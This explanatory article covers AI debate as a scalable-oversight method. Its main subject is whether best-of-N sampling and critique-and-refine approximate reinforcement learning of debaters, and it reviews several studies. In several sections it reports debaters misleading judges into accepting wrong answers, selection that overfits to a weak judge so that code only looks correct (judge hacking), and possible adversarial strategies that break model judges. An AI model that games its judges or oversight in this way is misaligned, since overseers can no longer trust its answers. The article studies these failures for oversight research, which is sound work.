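# Best-of-N sampling as a stand-in for reinforcement learning of AI debaters

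## Why researchers use sampling instead of training AI debaters

Debate is a proposed way of training AI systems to answer questions when people cannot check the answers themselves. Two models argue about an answer in front of a judge, either a human or another model, and training rewards the model that the judge picks as the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a remedy for a weakness in training on human ratings. A person who rates answers one at a time will reward a bad answer if its flaw is too subtle to notice. A second model that can win by exposing the flaw may point it out, and the first model can reply if the objection is mistaken.

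Much of the later experimental work on debate with language models doesn't train the debaters. Instead, researchers take an existing model, draw several arguments from it and keep the one that a judge finds most persuasive, or they have a model criticize an argument and rewrite it. They treat the result as a preview of what a trained debater would produce. The accuracy of this preview is still disputed, and it depends partly on what the researcher wants to predict.

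### The 2018 proposal

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two agents receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, before a judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. Each agent tries to maximize its own probability of winning, and the game is zero-sum because one agent's gain is the other's loss.

Their worked example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of the passport problem or its solution. The judge also did not have to read every consideration for and against both places, because the debate followed one line of argument to a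 point the judge could settle.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They support this hope with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to polynomial-time computation can handle problems in the class NP by checking single answers, and can decide any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate between optimal players. PSPACE contains NP and is widely believed to be much larger.

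The theorem assumes optimal play, and training is how models approach it. The 2018 proposal uses self-play, in which copies of a model debate each other and reinforcement learning updates them on the judge's verdicts, much as programs such as AlphaZero learned Go by playing themselves. Irving and colleagues warn that the agents might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to the next dishonest variation. This failure would unfold over many updates, so researchers can't observe it in an experiment on a model with fixed weights.

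In this scheme, debates help train the model that answers the user's questions. After training, the model can answer without a debate.

Debate can also be used to help a judge answer a question now, rather than to train a model. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied this second use in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models argued for opposing answers to a question about a story the judge had not read, and the researchers counted how often the judge picked the right answer. Transcripts from such an experiment can look just like those from a training run, but the second use requires only that the judge end up well informed. For training, researchers also need to know how the model changes after thousands of verdicts have rewarded it for winning.

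### What each method does to a debater

All three methods start from a base policy, which is the model's distribution over arguments before any selection or training. A language model usually writes a different argument each time it is given the same question and prompt, and some of these arguments will be more convincing to the judge than others.

Reinforcement learning changes the distribution of arguments by changing the model's weights. The model writes arguments, the judge gives verdicts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make arguments like the winning ones more probable and arguments like the losing ones less probable. The adjusted model then writes the next batch, and these small updates accumulate. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, a habit that wins on one question can spread to the others. Under self-play, the opponent also changes, so an argument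 that won early in training may lose later.

Best-of-N doesn't change the model. The researcher draws N arguments from the base policy, has a selection judge score them, and keeps the one with the highest score. This is usually labeled Bo16 when N = 16. Suppose that one draft in ten contains a telling quotation, and that the selection judge always prefers such a draft. A single draw has the quotation 10% of the time, while Bo16 has it about 81% of the time, since the chance that all sixteen drafts lack it is 0.9 to the sixteenth power. The selected output resembles that of a model that has learned to quote well, even though the base policy will still quote well in only one draft out of ten on the next question.

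Critique-and-refine also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but instead of choosing among finished drafts, the model criticizes a draft argument and rewrites it, once or repeatedly. In the version that Khan and colleagues used, a separate model wrote several critiques of the draft, a scoring model graded them, and the debater used the most helpful one to revise its argument. The revised argument can contain a point that none of the original drafts had. How much it improves depends on whether the model can recognize flaws in its own side's case.

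Both shortcuts need a scorer, and the choice of scorer affects how to interpret the results. A debater selected by one judge may rely on an appeal that works only on that judge, so careful researchers also report results from a held-out judge, which plays no part in selection.

### The case for sampling

The most basic reason is that outside researchers often cannot train the strongest models. A developer that sells a model through an API (an interface for sending it requests over the internet) usually keeps the weights private, so an outside researcher can request sixteen arguments from the model but cannot run an arbitrary training algorithm on it. Sampling therefore allows experiments on frontier models, which is important for debate because a weak model may fail simply by arguing badly.

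Sampling also makes it easier to isolate the effects of debate rules. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that uses best-of-N as a substitute for self-play training, wants to compare sets of rules that differ in, for example, whether a critic may attack the proposer's answer and whether the proposer may offer a rebuttal. If a researcher trains one model under each set of rules and the results differ, the cause may be the rules, the learning rate, the batch size or an unlucky random seed. Using a frozen model removes those sources of training noise. The researcher can also select more strongly among the proposer's outputs while leaving the critic unselected, or the reverse, which is awkward to arrange when both are learning at once.

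Low cost is not always a good reason to choose sampling. Selecting for one debater at a time is inexpensive, since a three-round debate with Bo16 on both sides takes 96 drafts plus the scoring. Selecting for several turns together takes far more, because every proposal needs its own pool of critiques and every critique its own pool of rebuttals. Arcadia Alignment drew 50 proposals, 50 critiques of each proposal and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or about 52,500 calls to the debater model per question. The group estimated the cost at roughly $500 per question with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at batch prices, compared with about $3 for the judging. A researcher who has open weights and a modest model might spend less by training it. For the $500, a researcher can use a frontier model as the debater and reanalyse the same pool of arguments at many selection strengths.

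Best-of-N works best when the judge gives a fine-grained score, because a plain yes or no leaves many drafts tied. Arcadia Alignment derived the score from the probabilities that the judge model assigned to the words "yes" and "no", which limited it to open judge models that expose those probabilities.

### Three outcomes that a stand-in might predict

The claim that best-of-N approximates reinforcement learning is incomplete until someone says which outcome it approximates. Debate experiments report three.

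Persuasiveness is how often a debater wins, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Khan and colleagues define the win rate as the share of questions on which the judge picks that debater's answer, averaged over both assignments of the answers because some are easier to defend than others. When a model debates a copy of itself, this average is always one half, however skilled the model is, so they compare debaters by matching different ones against each other and fitting Elo ratings, as in chess. A debater rated E1 should beat one rated E2 with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400)), so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

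Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is correct, so measuring it requires knowing the correct answers. Khan and colleagues measure it in debates between copies of the same model and compare it with consultancy, a baseline in which a single model argues to the judge with no opponent. The consultant defends the correct answer in half of the runs and the wrong one in the rest, so a consultant that always convinced the judge would leave the judge right exactly half the time. Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, but rose as debaters became more persuasive.

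Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, whatever the judge decides. Arcadia Alignment makes it the main measure because it is the outcome closest to the purpose of the 2018 proposal, in which the user receives the answer and never sees a debate. An experiment that assigns each debater an answer in advance, as that of Khan and colleagues did, cannot measure proposer accuracy because the researcher has already fixed how often each side is right.

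The invented figures below show how the three can diverge. Each row covers 100 questions. A proposer answers each question, and the judge accepts or rejects the answer. The proposer wins when the judge accepts. The judge is right when it accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one.

| Case | Correct answers proposed | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's win rate | Judge accuracy |
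|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50 | 40 | 20 | 60% | 70% |
| Proposer sounds more confident | 45 | 43 | 37 | 80% | 61% |
| Proposer explains more clearly | 50 | 48 | 14 | 62% | 84% |
| Proposer solves more, critic attacks everything | 70 | 45 | 10 | 55% | 65% |

In the second row, the proposer wins far more often, but its answers and the judge's verdicts both get worse. Arcadia Alignment saw the proposer's half of this pattern on a set of programming problems. When the group selected solutions directly for a weak judge's approval, with no critic, the win rate rose and the share of correct solutions fell. In the third row, the judge improves a great deal, but the proposer's answers don't improve at all. A researcher looking for a way to help judges would be pleased with that result, but one looking for a training signal would learn little from it.

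In the last row, the proposer gives many more correct answers than at the start, yet it wins less often and the judge is wrong more often, because an aggressive critic talks the judge out of correct answers. Training could still produce such a proposer. Arcadia Alignment notes that the judge's verdicts only have to be informative on average, just as an imperfect reward model can still improve a model trained on it. The proposer still gains by being correct if the judge accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones (here 45 in 70 against 10 in 30).

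### The dispute over how good the approximation is

The disagreement surfaced in 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, in the comments under the post announcing the paper by Khan and colleagues. One reader was surprised by what "more persuasive" meant in the paper. The reader had expected the researchers to optimize the debaters using the judge's gradient, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network improves by following the derivatives of another network's score. Because the paper used only inference-time methods, the reader concluded that its result generalized much less than the title suggested.

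Khan, a co-author of the paper, replied in a comment collected in *All of Akbir Khan's Comments + Replies* that best-of-N is "a really good approximation of what happens under RL-finetuning", and added that such fine-tuning is the natural way for a model to learn multi-turn debate. His co-author Dan Valentine also replied, but thought best-of-N was a reasonable approximation only of "moderate amounts of RL training". He expected real training to apply much more optimization pressure and produce a wider spread of Elo ratings. The reader was not persuaded and called the paper's approach "weak inference time stuff".

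Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both need only the judge's verdicts, not its gradient, so both can use a human judge. Avoiding the gradient is therefore not an advantage of sampling over reinforcement learning. The methods differ in how strongly they optimize the debater's arguments to win the judge's verdict, and only reinforcement learning carries the results over to later debates, because it updates the debater's weights.

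On that narrower point, Valentine's version is easier to defend than Khan's. Neither of them offered a measurement in the exchange, and the paper could not have supplied one, because it had no trained debater to compare with the sampled ones. In another comment, Valentine considered human debaters who know that their judge is a language model and try strange adversarial strategies on it. He wrote that he would not be surprised if these worked well enough to break the link between persuasiveness and judge accuracy, which was the paper's main finding. A long training run might also find such strategies, but sixteen drafts from a model that was not trained to debate are unlikely to include them.

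Arcadia Alignment takes a position between the two sides, calling a positive result under best-of-N necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning to work with a given set of rules. It cites win rates that shift by more than 20 percentage points, and cases in which selection had already begun to reduce accuracy, as evidence that best-of-N optimises strongly enough to be informative. It concedes that selecting separately on each question cannot show whether a trick learned on one question would transfer to the rest, and that reinforcement learning may favour the tricks that work on every question.

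The "not sufficient" half of that claim looks right, but the "necessary" half is more doubtful. A set of rules might show no gain under best-of-N because the base policy almost never writes the arguments that would win under those rules, and training might make such arguments common over many small steps. So a failure under sampling is a reason to expect trouble from a training run, but not proof of it. Valentine's "moderate amounts" is a more precise idea, and researchers can test it if they can place a best-of-N debater and a trained debater on the same scale. The usual scale is KL divergence, which measures in nats how far an optimized policy has moved from the base policy.

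## Selecting the most persuasive argument for one debater at a time

In the simplest form of best-of-N, the researcher picks a debater's next argument without considering how the opponent will answer it. The researcher does this separately for each side in each round, so a three-round debate involves six selections.

### Scoring drafts against a dummy opponent

In the debates that Khan and colleagues ran, both sides write their arguments for a round at the same time, so when the selection judge scores one side's drafts, the other side's argument doesn't exist yet. The researchers put a fixed sentence in its place: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."

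1. Give the debater the question, its assigned answer and the transcript so far, and draw N drafts.
2. Strip out the private reasoning that precedes each argument, and check any quotations.
3. Add one draft to the transcript, with the dummy sentence as the opponent's argument.
4. Ask the selection judge whether answer A or answer B is more likely to be correct, and record the log-probability of the letter that this debater is defending.
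5. Do the same for the other drafts, and keep the one with the highest score.
6. Put both sides' chosen arguments into the transcript, drop the dummy sentences, and start the next round.

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge model gives to a letter, so the best possible score is zero. Scoring takes little compute because the judge model produces only a single token (a word or part of a word). Khan and colleagues used an API that returned only the five most probable tokens. If the debater's letter was not among these, they gave the draft a score of −100, which in practice ruled it out.

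The judge scores each draft against the dummy sentence, so the two debaters' drafts don't have to be matched against each other. When both debaters use Bo16, this takes 32 judge calls per round, while scoring every pairing of drafts would take 256. Using the dummy also keeps each debater's selection independent of the other's.

The selection judge scores each draft without seeing how the opponent would reply, so a bold claim that the opponent could refute with one quotation may score higher than a careful claim that would survive. From the second round on, the judge sees the opponent's earlier arguments, so selection can reward a good rebuttal. It still can't reward an opening for leaving the opponent with no good answer. Selection over a tree of possible replies can do that, but it takes much more compute.

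In the first round, scoring against a dummy opponent is close to scoring a consultant, since only one side has presented evidence. In the results below, selection in consultancy tends to help the wrong answer, so the real opponent has to undo that effect later in the debate.

A dummy opponent also pushes scores towards the top of the scale. Khan and colleagues give an example of two drafts arguing that a story's narrator doesn't see another character as a hero, with scores that correspond to probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%. Both drafts easily beat an opponent who offers no evidence, and the choice between them depends on a small difference in the judge's confidence. When many drafts score above 99%, their ranking may be mostly noise.

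### Asking a model to compare the drafts

Another method is to show a model all the drafts and ask it which is most persuasive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did this with four drafts per argument in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They had no access to log-probabilities from their debater, Gemini Pro 1.5, and they thought it more principled to compare the arguments with one another than with a dummy.

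They also had the debater model, Gemini Pro 1.5, choose the argument instead of the judge, because they expected it to be the strongest evaluator available. When the judge is a weaker model such as Gemma7B, the experiment therefore tests arguments that Gemini Pro 1.5 finds persuasive, which may not be the ones that persuade Gemma7B. Reinforcement learning on the judge's verdicts would favor whatever persuades Gemma7B, whereas selection by the debater model does so only where the two models find the same arguments persuasive.

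Direct comparison also has the practical drawback that it picks a winner without scoring each draft, so the researcher can't reuse the same pool to see which draft would have won with a smaller N. With separate scores, a pool of sixteen drafts also provides results for Bo2, Bo4 and Bo8.

### The experiment on hidden stories

Khan and colleagues built their main experiment on science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, and the debaters could read them but the judge could not. Each question had two answers, the correct one and the wrong one that human annotators had rated the best distractor. The researchers kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time answered correctly and that fewer than half of annotators answered correctly after 45 seconds with the text.

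The debaters could quote the story, and a simple program marked each quotation as verified if its words matched the text exactly, apart from punctuation and capital letters. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Debates ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. A consultant had up to 300 words per round, so that the judge would read about as much text under both protocols.

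When GPT-4-Turbo was both expert and judge, and the experts used best-of-16 sampling, the judge was right 76% of the time in debates and 54% in consultancies. It was right 48% of the time without any arguments and about 92% with the full story. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. The human result is stronger evidence about selection because GPT-4-Turbo chose the arguments without using any human preferences.

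These figures compare protocols at one level of optimization. To see what happens as debaters become more persuasive, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of 20 debaters. They took four models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3), varied N, and included critique-and-refine versions of some. They used a Swiss tournament, which pairs competitors with similar records in each round, rather than a full round-robin, which would have needed 190 pairings. They stopped after four rounds and 40 matches. Each match covered 291 questions, with the debaters arguing both sides of each.

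Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy rises with persuasiveness in a second stage, in which every debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. Debaters were generally more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the highly rated debaters. In consultancy, a larger N helped consultants defending the wrong answer more than those defending the right one, so judge accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, which leaves more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones.

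The rise in accuracy can't be attributed to best-of-N alone, because the 20 debaters also differ in their underlying model, which predicted persuasiveness better than N did. The trend remains when Khan and colleagues plot only the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, but that plot still mixes two models. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that better debaters help a judge in this setting than it is that raising N for a single model helps.

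### How much a larger N adds

Khan and colleagues give numbers for three of the Elo ratings, with Claude 2.1 without selection set at zero: 141 for GPT-4-Turbo with Bo16, 79 for Claude 2.1 with Bo4, and −60 for GPT-3.5-Turbo with Bo16. Each rating belongs to a different model, so the table isolates the effect of N by using matches between versions of the same model. It gives the win rate of the version with the larger N under each of three judges. The last column converts the win rate under GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the selection judge, into an Elo lead.

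| Match | GPT-4-Turbo judge | Claude 2.1 judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo judge | Elo lead (GPT-4-Turbo judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Bo16 against Bo1 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% | 214 |
| Claude 2.1, Bo4 against Bo1 | 59.9% | 58.5% | 54.9% | 70 |
| Claude 2.1, Bo16 against Bo4 | 55.6% | 52.4% | 54.8% | 39 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, Bo16 against Bo4 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 53.4% | 24 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, Bo32 against Bo16 | 49.5% | 49.1% | 50.3% | −3 |

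With 582 debates per match, the standard error of a win rate is about two percentage points if the debates are independent. GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain is much larger than that, but GPT-4-Turbo's gain from raising N from 4 to 16 could be noise. All three judges favored Bo16, but they read the same transcripts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate matches would be. For Claude 2.1, choosing the best of four drafts helped slightly more than switching to unselected GPT-4-Turbo, which beat unselected Claude 2.1 in 58.2% of debates under the GPT-4-Turbo judge.

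Khan and colleagues report that persuasiveness levels off beyond Bo16 for GPT-4-Turbo. They note a possible confound, since they sampled at a temperature of 0.8 up to Bo16 but 1.0 for Bo32. Temperature controls how random the model's output is, and the higher setting may have produced more varied but worse drafts. The temperature change can't explain all of the flattening, because Bo16 beat Bo8 only 50.4% of the time under the GPT-4-Turbo judge, and both used a temperature of 0.8. The near-certain scores that a dummy opponent produces could also contribute to the flattening.

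Bo1 has a similar problem. The unselected debaters used a temperature of 0.4, so comparing Bo1 with Bo4 changes both the temperature and the number of drafts. A cleaner design would draw one pool of drafts at one temperature, use a random draft as Bo1, and compute the results for larger N from the same pool.

### Weaker results on other tasks

Kenton and colleagues tested a much wider range of questions, sampling 128 from each of nine tasks. The debaters had a text that the judge could not see in three tasks. Five others covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge with no hidden text, and one combined text with images. The judges ranged from Gemma7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

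Using a single draft instead of best-of-4 made no substantial difference to judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this "a mildly negative sign for debate as a training protocol", since researchers use best-of-N as a proxy for training. This is a fairly weak test of the proxy, because they drew only four drafts and let the debater model choose among them. Judge accuracy alone also can't show whether selection failed to make the arguments more persuasive or helped both sides equally. Before drawing a conclusion about debate from this result, researchers should check whether a debater with selection beats one without it.

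Kenton and colleagues also compared Elo ratings with judge accuracy for five debaters: four different models without selection, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4. On the tasks with a hidden text, higher-rated debaters led to higher judge accuracy. On the text-only tasks without a hidden text, the debaters differed less in both rating and accuracy. They did not find the clear pattern from the earlier tournament, in which the advantage of defending the truth grows with the debater's rating. Only one of the five debaters used selection, so the comparison mainly reflects differences between models.

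The two papers use different rating scales. Kenton and colleagues divide the rating difference by 500 in the Elo formula, while Khan and colleagues divide it by 400. A 100-point lead therefore means a win rate of about 61% in Kenton and colleagues' paper and 64% in Khan and colleagues'.

A smaller replication in 2024 reached a similar result on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems. The experimenters generated 100 wrong answers with supporting proofs, paired them with correct ones, and ran single-turn debates with seven debater models and four judges. Debate did only slightly better than consultancy and didn't consistently beat a judge working alone. Judge accuracy did not rise with the debaters' persuasiveness. This experiment, too, varied persuasiveness by changing models, so it casts doubt on the general link between persuasion and accuracy but doesn't test how best-of-N affects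 a given model.

The hidden text probably explains much of the difference. Khan and colleagues found that judges did best when debaters supplied only quotations, worse with both quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. They also found that best-of-N debaters used more verified quotations than unselected ones. If selection mostly picks drafts with better quotations, it should help the side with more good quotations to find, usually the correct one. In a mathematics problem, the judge already has all the evidence but lacks the ability to tell a sound step from an unsound one. Khan and colleagues had seen this limit in earlier trials on ten benchmarks with no hidden information. Debate between copies of GPT-4 did worse than asking the model directly on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

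A positive best-of-N result on hidden stories is therefore weak evidence that the same would hold for mathematics or code. Even for hidden stories, it does not show whether trained debaters would follow the same trend. Radhakrishnan had examined that question in 2023.

### Choosing the selection judge

A researcher imitating training should select drafts using the judge whose verdicts would serve as the reward. But if GPT-4-Turbo picks the best of sixteen drafts and then rates that draft above a random one, the higher Elo rating mainly confirms that the scoring works.

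The 2024 tournament offers some evidence that selection fits arguments to one judge. Claude 2.1 with Bo16 ranked fourth of 20 under GPT-4-Turbo, which had selected its arguments, but seventh when Claude 2.1 judged and eighth when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. In the table above, GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain from Bo16 also shrinks under the two held-out judges. Part of that shrinkage may occur because weaker judges spread all debaters over a narrower range of ratings, as Khan and colleagues found.

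They also tried selecting arguments with GPT-4-Base, which has no chat training, while keeping GPT-4-Turbo as the final judge. Judge accuracy fell and was less strongly linked to debater strength. They attribute this to the two models' different preferences, so they matched the selection judge to the final judge in their main runs. But GPT-4-Base was also strongly biased towards one answer position, so it may just have been a poor selector. In the tournament, accuracy still rose with debater strength for all three judges, two of which had no part in selection.

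The held-out judge should come from a different model family if possible, because some models favor text from their own family. In the GSM8K replication, the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5-Turbo debater. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the same bias led their Gemini judges to underrate GPT-3.5, but Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign of it.

Even several model judges may predict human verdicts poorly. In a follow-up with human judges, accuracy was very similar for debates between copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo (Elo −60) and between copies of Claude 2.1 (Elo 79), despite the 139-point gap. Accuracy for both was significantly lower than for GPT-4-Turbo, which is rated only 62 points above Claude 2.1. For a claim about human oversight, a small set of human verdicts is better evidence than another model judge.

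### Length, answer order and concessions

Model judges tend to prefer longer arguments, so best-of-N will favor length unless the researcher prevents it. Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words and found that Elo ratings rose with length. Stating a limit in the prompt is not enough, since Claude sometimes exceeded its target by 70 words. They therefore asked for 100 words and rejected drafts outside a range of 70 to 150. To end up with enough drafts, they generated three candidates for each one they needed, and shortened overlong ones if too few passed. A Bo16 turn can thus take 48 completions, and a three-round debate with selection on both sides can take 288 instead of 96. Kenton and colleagues relied on a 150-word limit in the prompt, and the debater prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also sets a word limit.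 Researchers who use only an instruction should at least report the average length of selected and unselected arguments.

Judges also favor answers because of their position in the prompt. Khan and colleagues judged each transcript twice, once with the answers and debaters swapped. Their prompts kept names and answer letters out of the arguments so that they could make the swap without rerunning the debate. High confidence does not rule out this bias, because GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after a swap while remaining more than 98% confident. Kenton and colleagues found that randomizing the order gave the same average accuracy as judging both orders, with half as many judgments and slightly more variance. Speaking order can matter too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about Covid and climate, whether the correct debater spoke first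 affected GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge more than Qwen-2.5-7B's.

Position bias affects the two selection methods differently. When the judge scores each draft against a dummy, every draft for that side occupies the same position, so a constant bias raises or lowers all the scores and largely preserves their ranking. When a model compares the drafts side by side, the bias can decide which draft wins, so the researcher should shuffle the drafts and ideally repeat the comparison in another order.

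Concessions are harder to handle. Models trained on human feedback often concede when the researcher has assigned them the false answer. This makes the judge's task trivial and inflates accuracy without any contribution from the debate protocol. Khan and colleagues found that debaters conceded even after explicit instructions not to, and that rewording a small part of a consultant prompt caused concessions on an extra 3% of questions. Researchers who ban concessions outright as a precaution, as the 2026 prompt does, therefore still have to check whether the ban works.

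Several of their other measures helped. They chose false answers with some plausible support in the story, and added a message in which the debater restated the answer it would defend. They gave both sides the same prompt because telling one debater that its answer was wrong, or advising it on deception, made it more likely to confess. They tuned prompts for Elo instead of judge accuracy because a debater that concedes lowers its own rating but raises judge accuracy. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) likewise measures persuasiveness separately from judge accuracy, using win rates averaged over both assignments.

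A debater can also argue half-heartedly without conceding. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) splits each debater's rating by whether the assigned position matches the model's prior view, and finds that models are more persuasive when it does. A researcher can apply the same split to best-of-N debaters to see whether selection helps more when the model agrees or disagrees with its assigned position.

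Selection may help the debater defending the false answer more than the one defending the true answer. In the 2024 experiment, the best and worst of sixteen drafts differed more in score when the debater was defending the false answer, so selection had more weak drafts to discard on that side. Some of these were probably concessions, which the selection judge would score badly. Raising N can then lower judge accuracy just by removing concessions, even if the remaining arguments are no more misleading than before. Counting concessions at each value of N lets the researcher separate this effect from that of more misleading arguments.

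## Selecting for proposer and critic together

Scoring drafts against a dummy opponent cannot reward an answer for holding up against the reply it would actually receive. To do that, the researcher has to sample replies to each draft before choosing the answer.

Arcadia Alignment selected for proposer and critic together in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, a post from July 2026. The researchers choose the proposer's answer by how well it holds up under criticism, and they can also select the critiques and rebuttals.

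### How the nested procedure works

For each question, the researcher builds a tree of possible debates and works backward from the end, much as a chess program does.

1. Draw a pool of solutions from the proposer.
2. Draw a pool of critiques for each solution and, if the rules allow a rebuttal, a pool of rebuttals to each critique.
3. Ask the judge to score every complete debate for the probability that the solution is correct.
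4. For each critique, give more weight to the rebuttals with high scores, and take the weighted average.
5. For each solution, give more weight to the critiques that leave it with a low score, and average again.
6. Give more weight to the solutions with high averages. The total weight on correct solutions is the proposer accuracy.

If both players chose perfectly, the proposer would pick the solution that scored highest after its most damaging critique, a rule known as minimax. The weights soften this rule by letting the researcher set how strongly each player favors its better moves.

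A short formula supplies the weights. Suppose that a pool holds P items, ranked by score from 1 (lowest) to P (highest), and that Bo(n) draws n of them with replacement and keeps the best. The kept item has rank r or lower only if all n draws do, which happens with probability (r/P)^n. Subtracting the probability that every draw falls below rank r leaves the probability that Bo(n) keeps the item of rank r:

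(r/P)^n − ((r−1)/P)^n

The researcher ranks critiques in reverse, so the critique with the lowest score for the proposer ranks highest. At n = 1 every item gets the same weight, which represents a player with no optimization. Larger values of n shift weight towards the highest-ranked items. One pool therefore gives results for every combination of proposer and critic strength.

The pool should be much larger than n. In a pool of 50, the top item gets 18% of the weight at Bo10 and 33% at Bo20, and the top five together get 65% and 88%. A Bo20 estimate therefore depends mostly on a handful of solutions per question, and a single wrong score near the top can change it substantially.

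### A worked example

Suppose the model has written three solutions and only A is correct. The invented scores below are the judge's probabilities that each solution is correct.

| Solution | Correct? | Judge alone | After each of two critiques | Critiques averaged | Bo2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.60 | 0.55, 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.513 |
| B | No | 0.80 | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.350 | 0.225 |
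| C | No | 0.50 | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.250 |

Without a critic, A ranks second of three, so Bo3 picks it with probability (2/3)^3 − (1/3)^3, or 26%. A random pick would be right 33% of the time, so selection makes the proposer less accurate, even though it raises the judge's expected score for the chosen solution from 0.63 to 0.74.

If we add a critic with no optimization, both critiques of a solution count equally. One critique of B sharply lowers its score, so B's average falls to 0.35. A then ranks highest, and Bo3 picks it with probability 1 − (2/3)^3, or about 70%.

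A Bo2 critic chooses the more damaging critique three quarters of the time. All three scores fall and B drops below C, but A is still first, so Bo3 still picks it 70% of the time. The stronger critic lowers the proposer's expected score from 0.47 to 0.43 but doesn't change the proposer's accuracy, which changes only when a correct solution and a wrong one swap ranks.

A stronger critic would help if the scores were different. If B scored 0.95 after the weak critique and 0.20 after the strong one, its average of 0.575 would beat A's 0.525, and Bo3 would again pick A only 26% of the time. A Bo2 critic would lower B's average to about 0.39, so A would again have the higher average. Selecting critiques matters most when a wrong solution looks better than the right one after a typical critique but not after an unusually good one.

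### The design and cost of the study

In its main runs, Arcadia Alignment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model, as the judge. It also tried two other debaters and two other open judges. The 28 questions came from three sets whose answers a program can check: LiveCodeBench (competitive programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples), and miniF2F (theorems to prove in the formal language Lean).

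The researchers kept questions on which Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in more than 5% and at most 60% of eight attempts, which means one to four successes. Each question therefore had correct solutions to select and many wrong ones to avoid. The prompts told every critic, even the "unoptimized" one, to attack the solution, to give a concrete failing input if it could, and never to concede.

With the pools of 50, 50 and 20 described earlier, rebuttals account for nearly all of the $500 cost per question. A tree that stops at the critiques needs 2,550 debater calls instead of 52,550. Adding a round of 20 responses to each rebuttal would take another million calls, or about $10,000 per question at the same price per call.

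At $500 each, the study's 28 questions cost $14,000. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, estimated that a 100-step training run with a 30-billion-parameter open model cost about $250, so the same money would pay for dozens of such runs.

### What happened when rounds were added

The fall in accuracy described earlier, when the group selected solutions only for the judge's approval, occurred on LiveCodeBench. On ARC-AGI-1, the same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points between Bo1 and Bo20. The judge's score evidently helped identify correct grids, but on LiveCodeBench selecting by it favoured programs that only looked right.

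A critic round countered the overfitting. On LiveCodeBench and miniF2F, adding critiques lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy, as in the worked example. Rebuttals then raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1. On miniF2F they lowered accuracy and gave the proposer a larger gain in win rate, probably because a Lean proof often depends on details such as whether a named lemma exists, and a judge that cannot run the proof can rely only on the proposer's assurance.

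More rounds also mean more text, so the gains might come from extra computation rather than from the argument. To check this, Arcadia Alignment gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal together, and selected its solutions without a critic. Extra thinking raised accuracy on all three sets, but selection against the judge still overfit on two. Debate beat extra thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 and lost to it on miniF2F. However, this control matches the number of tokens in one debate, not the cost of the whole tree. A proposer with the full $500 to spend on thinking or majority voting would be a harder baseline to beat.

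The researchers had chosen the questions for their difficulty, so they repeated the analysis on 30 random questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in some but not all of 50 attempts. The general pattern held, and the gain from rebuttals was larger on ARC-AGI-1.

Other work gives less support for rebuttals. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that, on code and logic problems, most of the benefit came from the critic's opening, while rebuttals neither improved nor worsened the verdict. In their forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they decline to conclude that rebuttals have no value in training. Their result and Arcadia Alignment's can both be right, because they measured the judge's verdicts on given answers, while Arcadia Alignment measured which answer selection favors.

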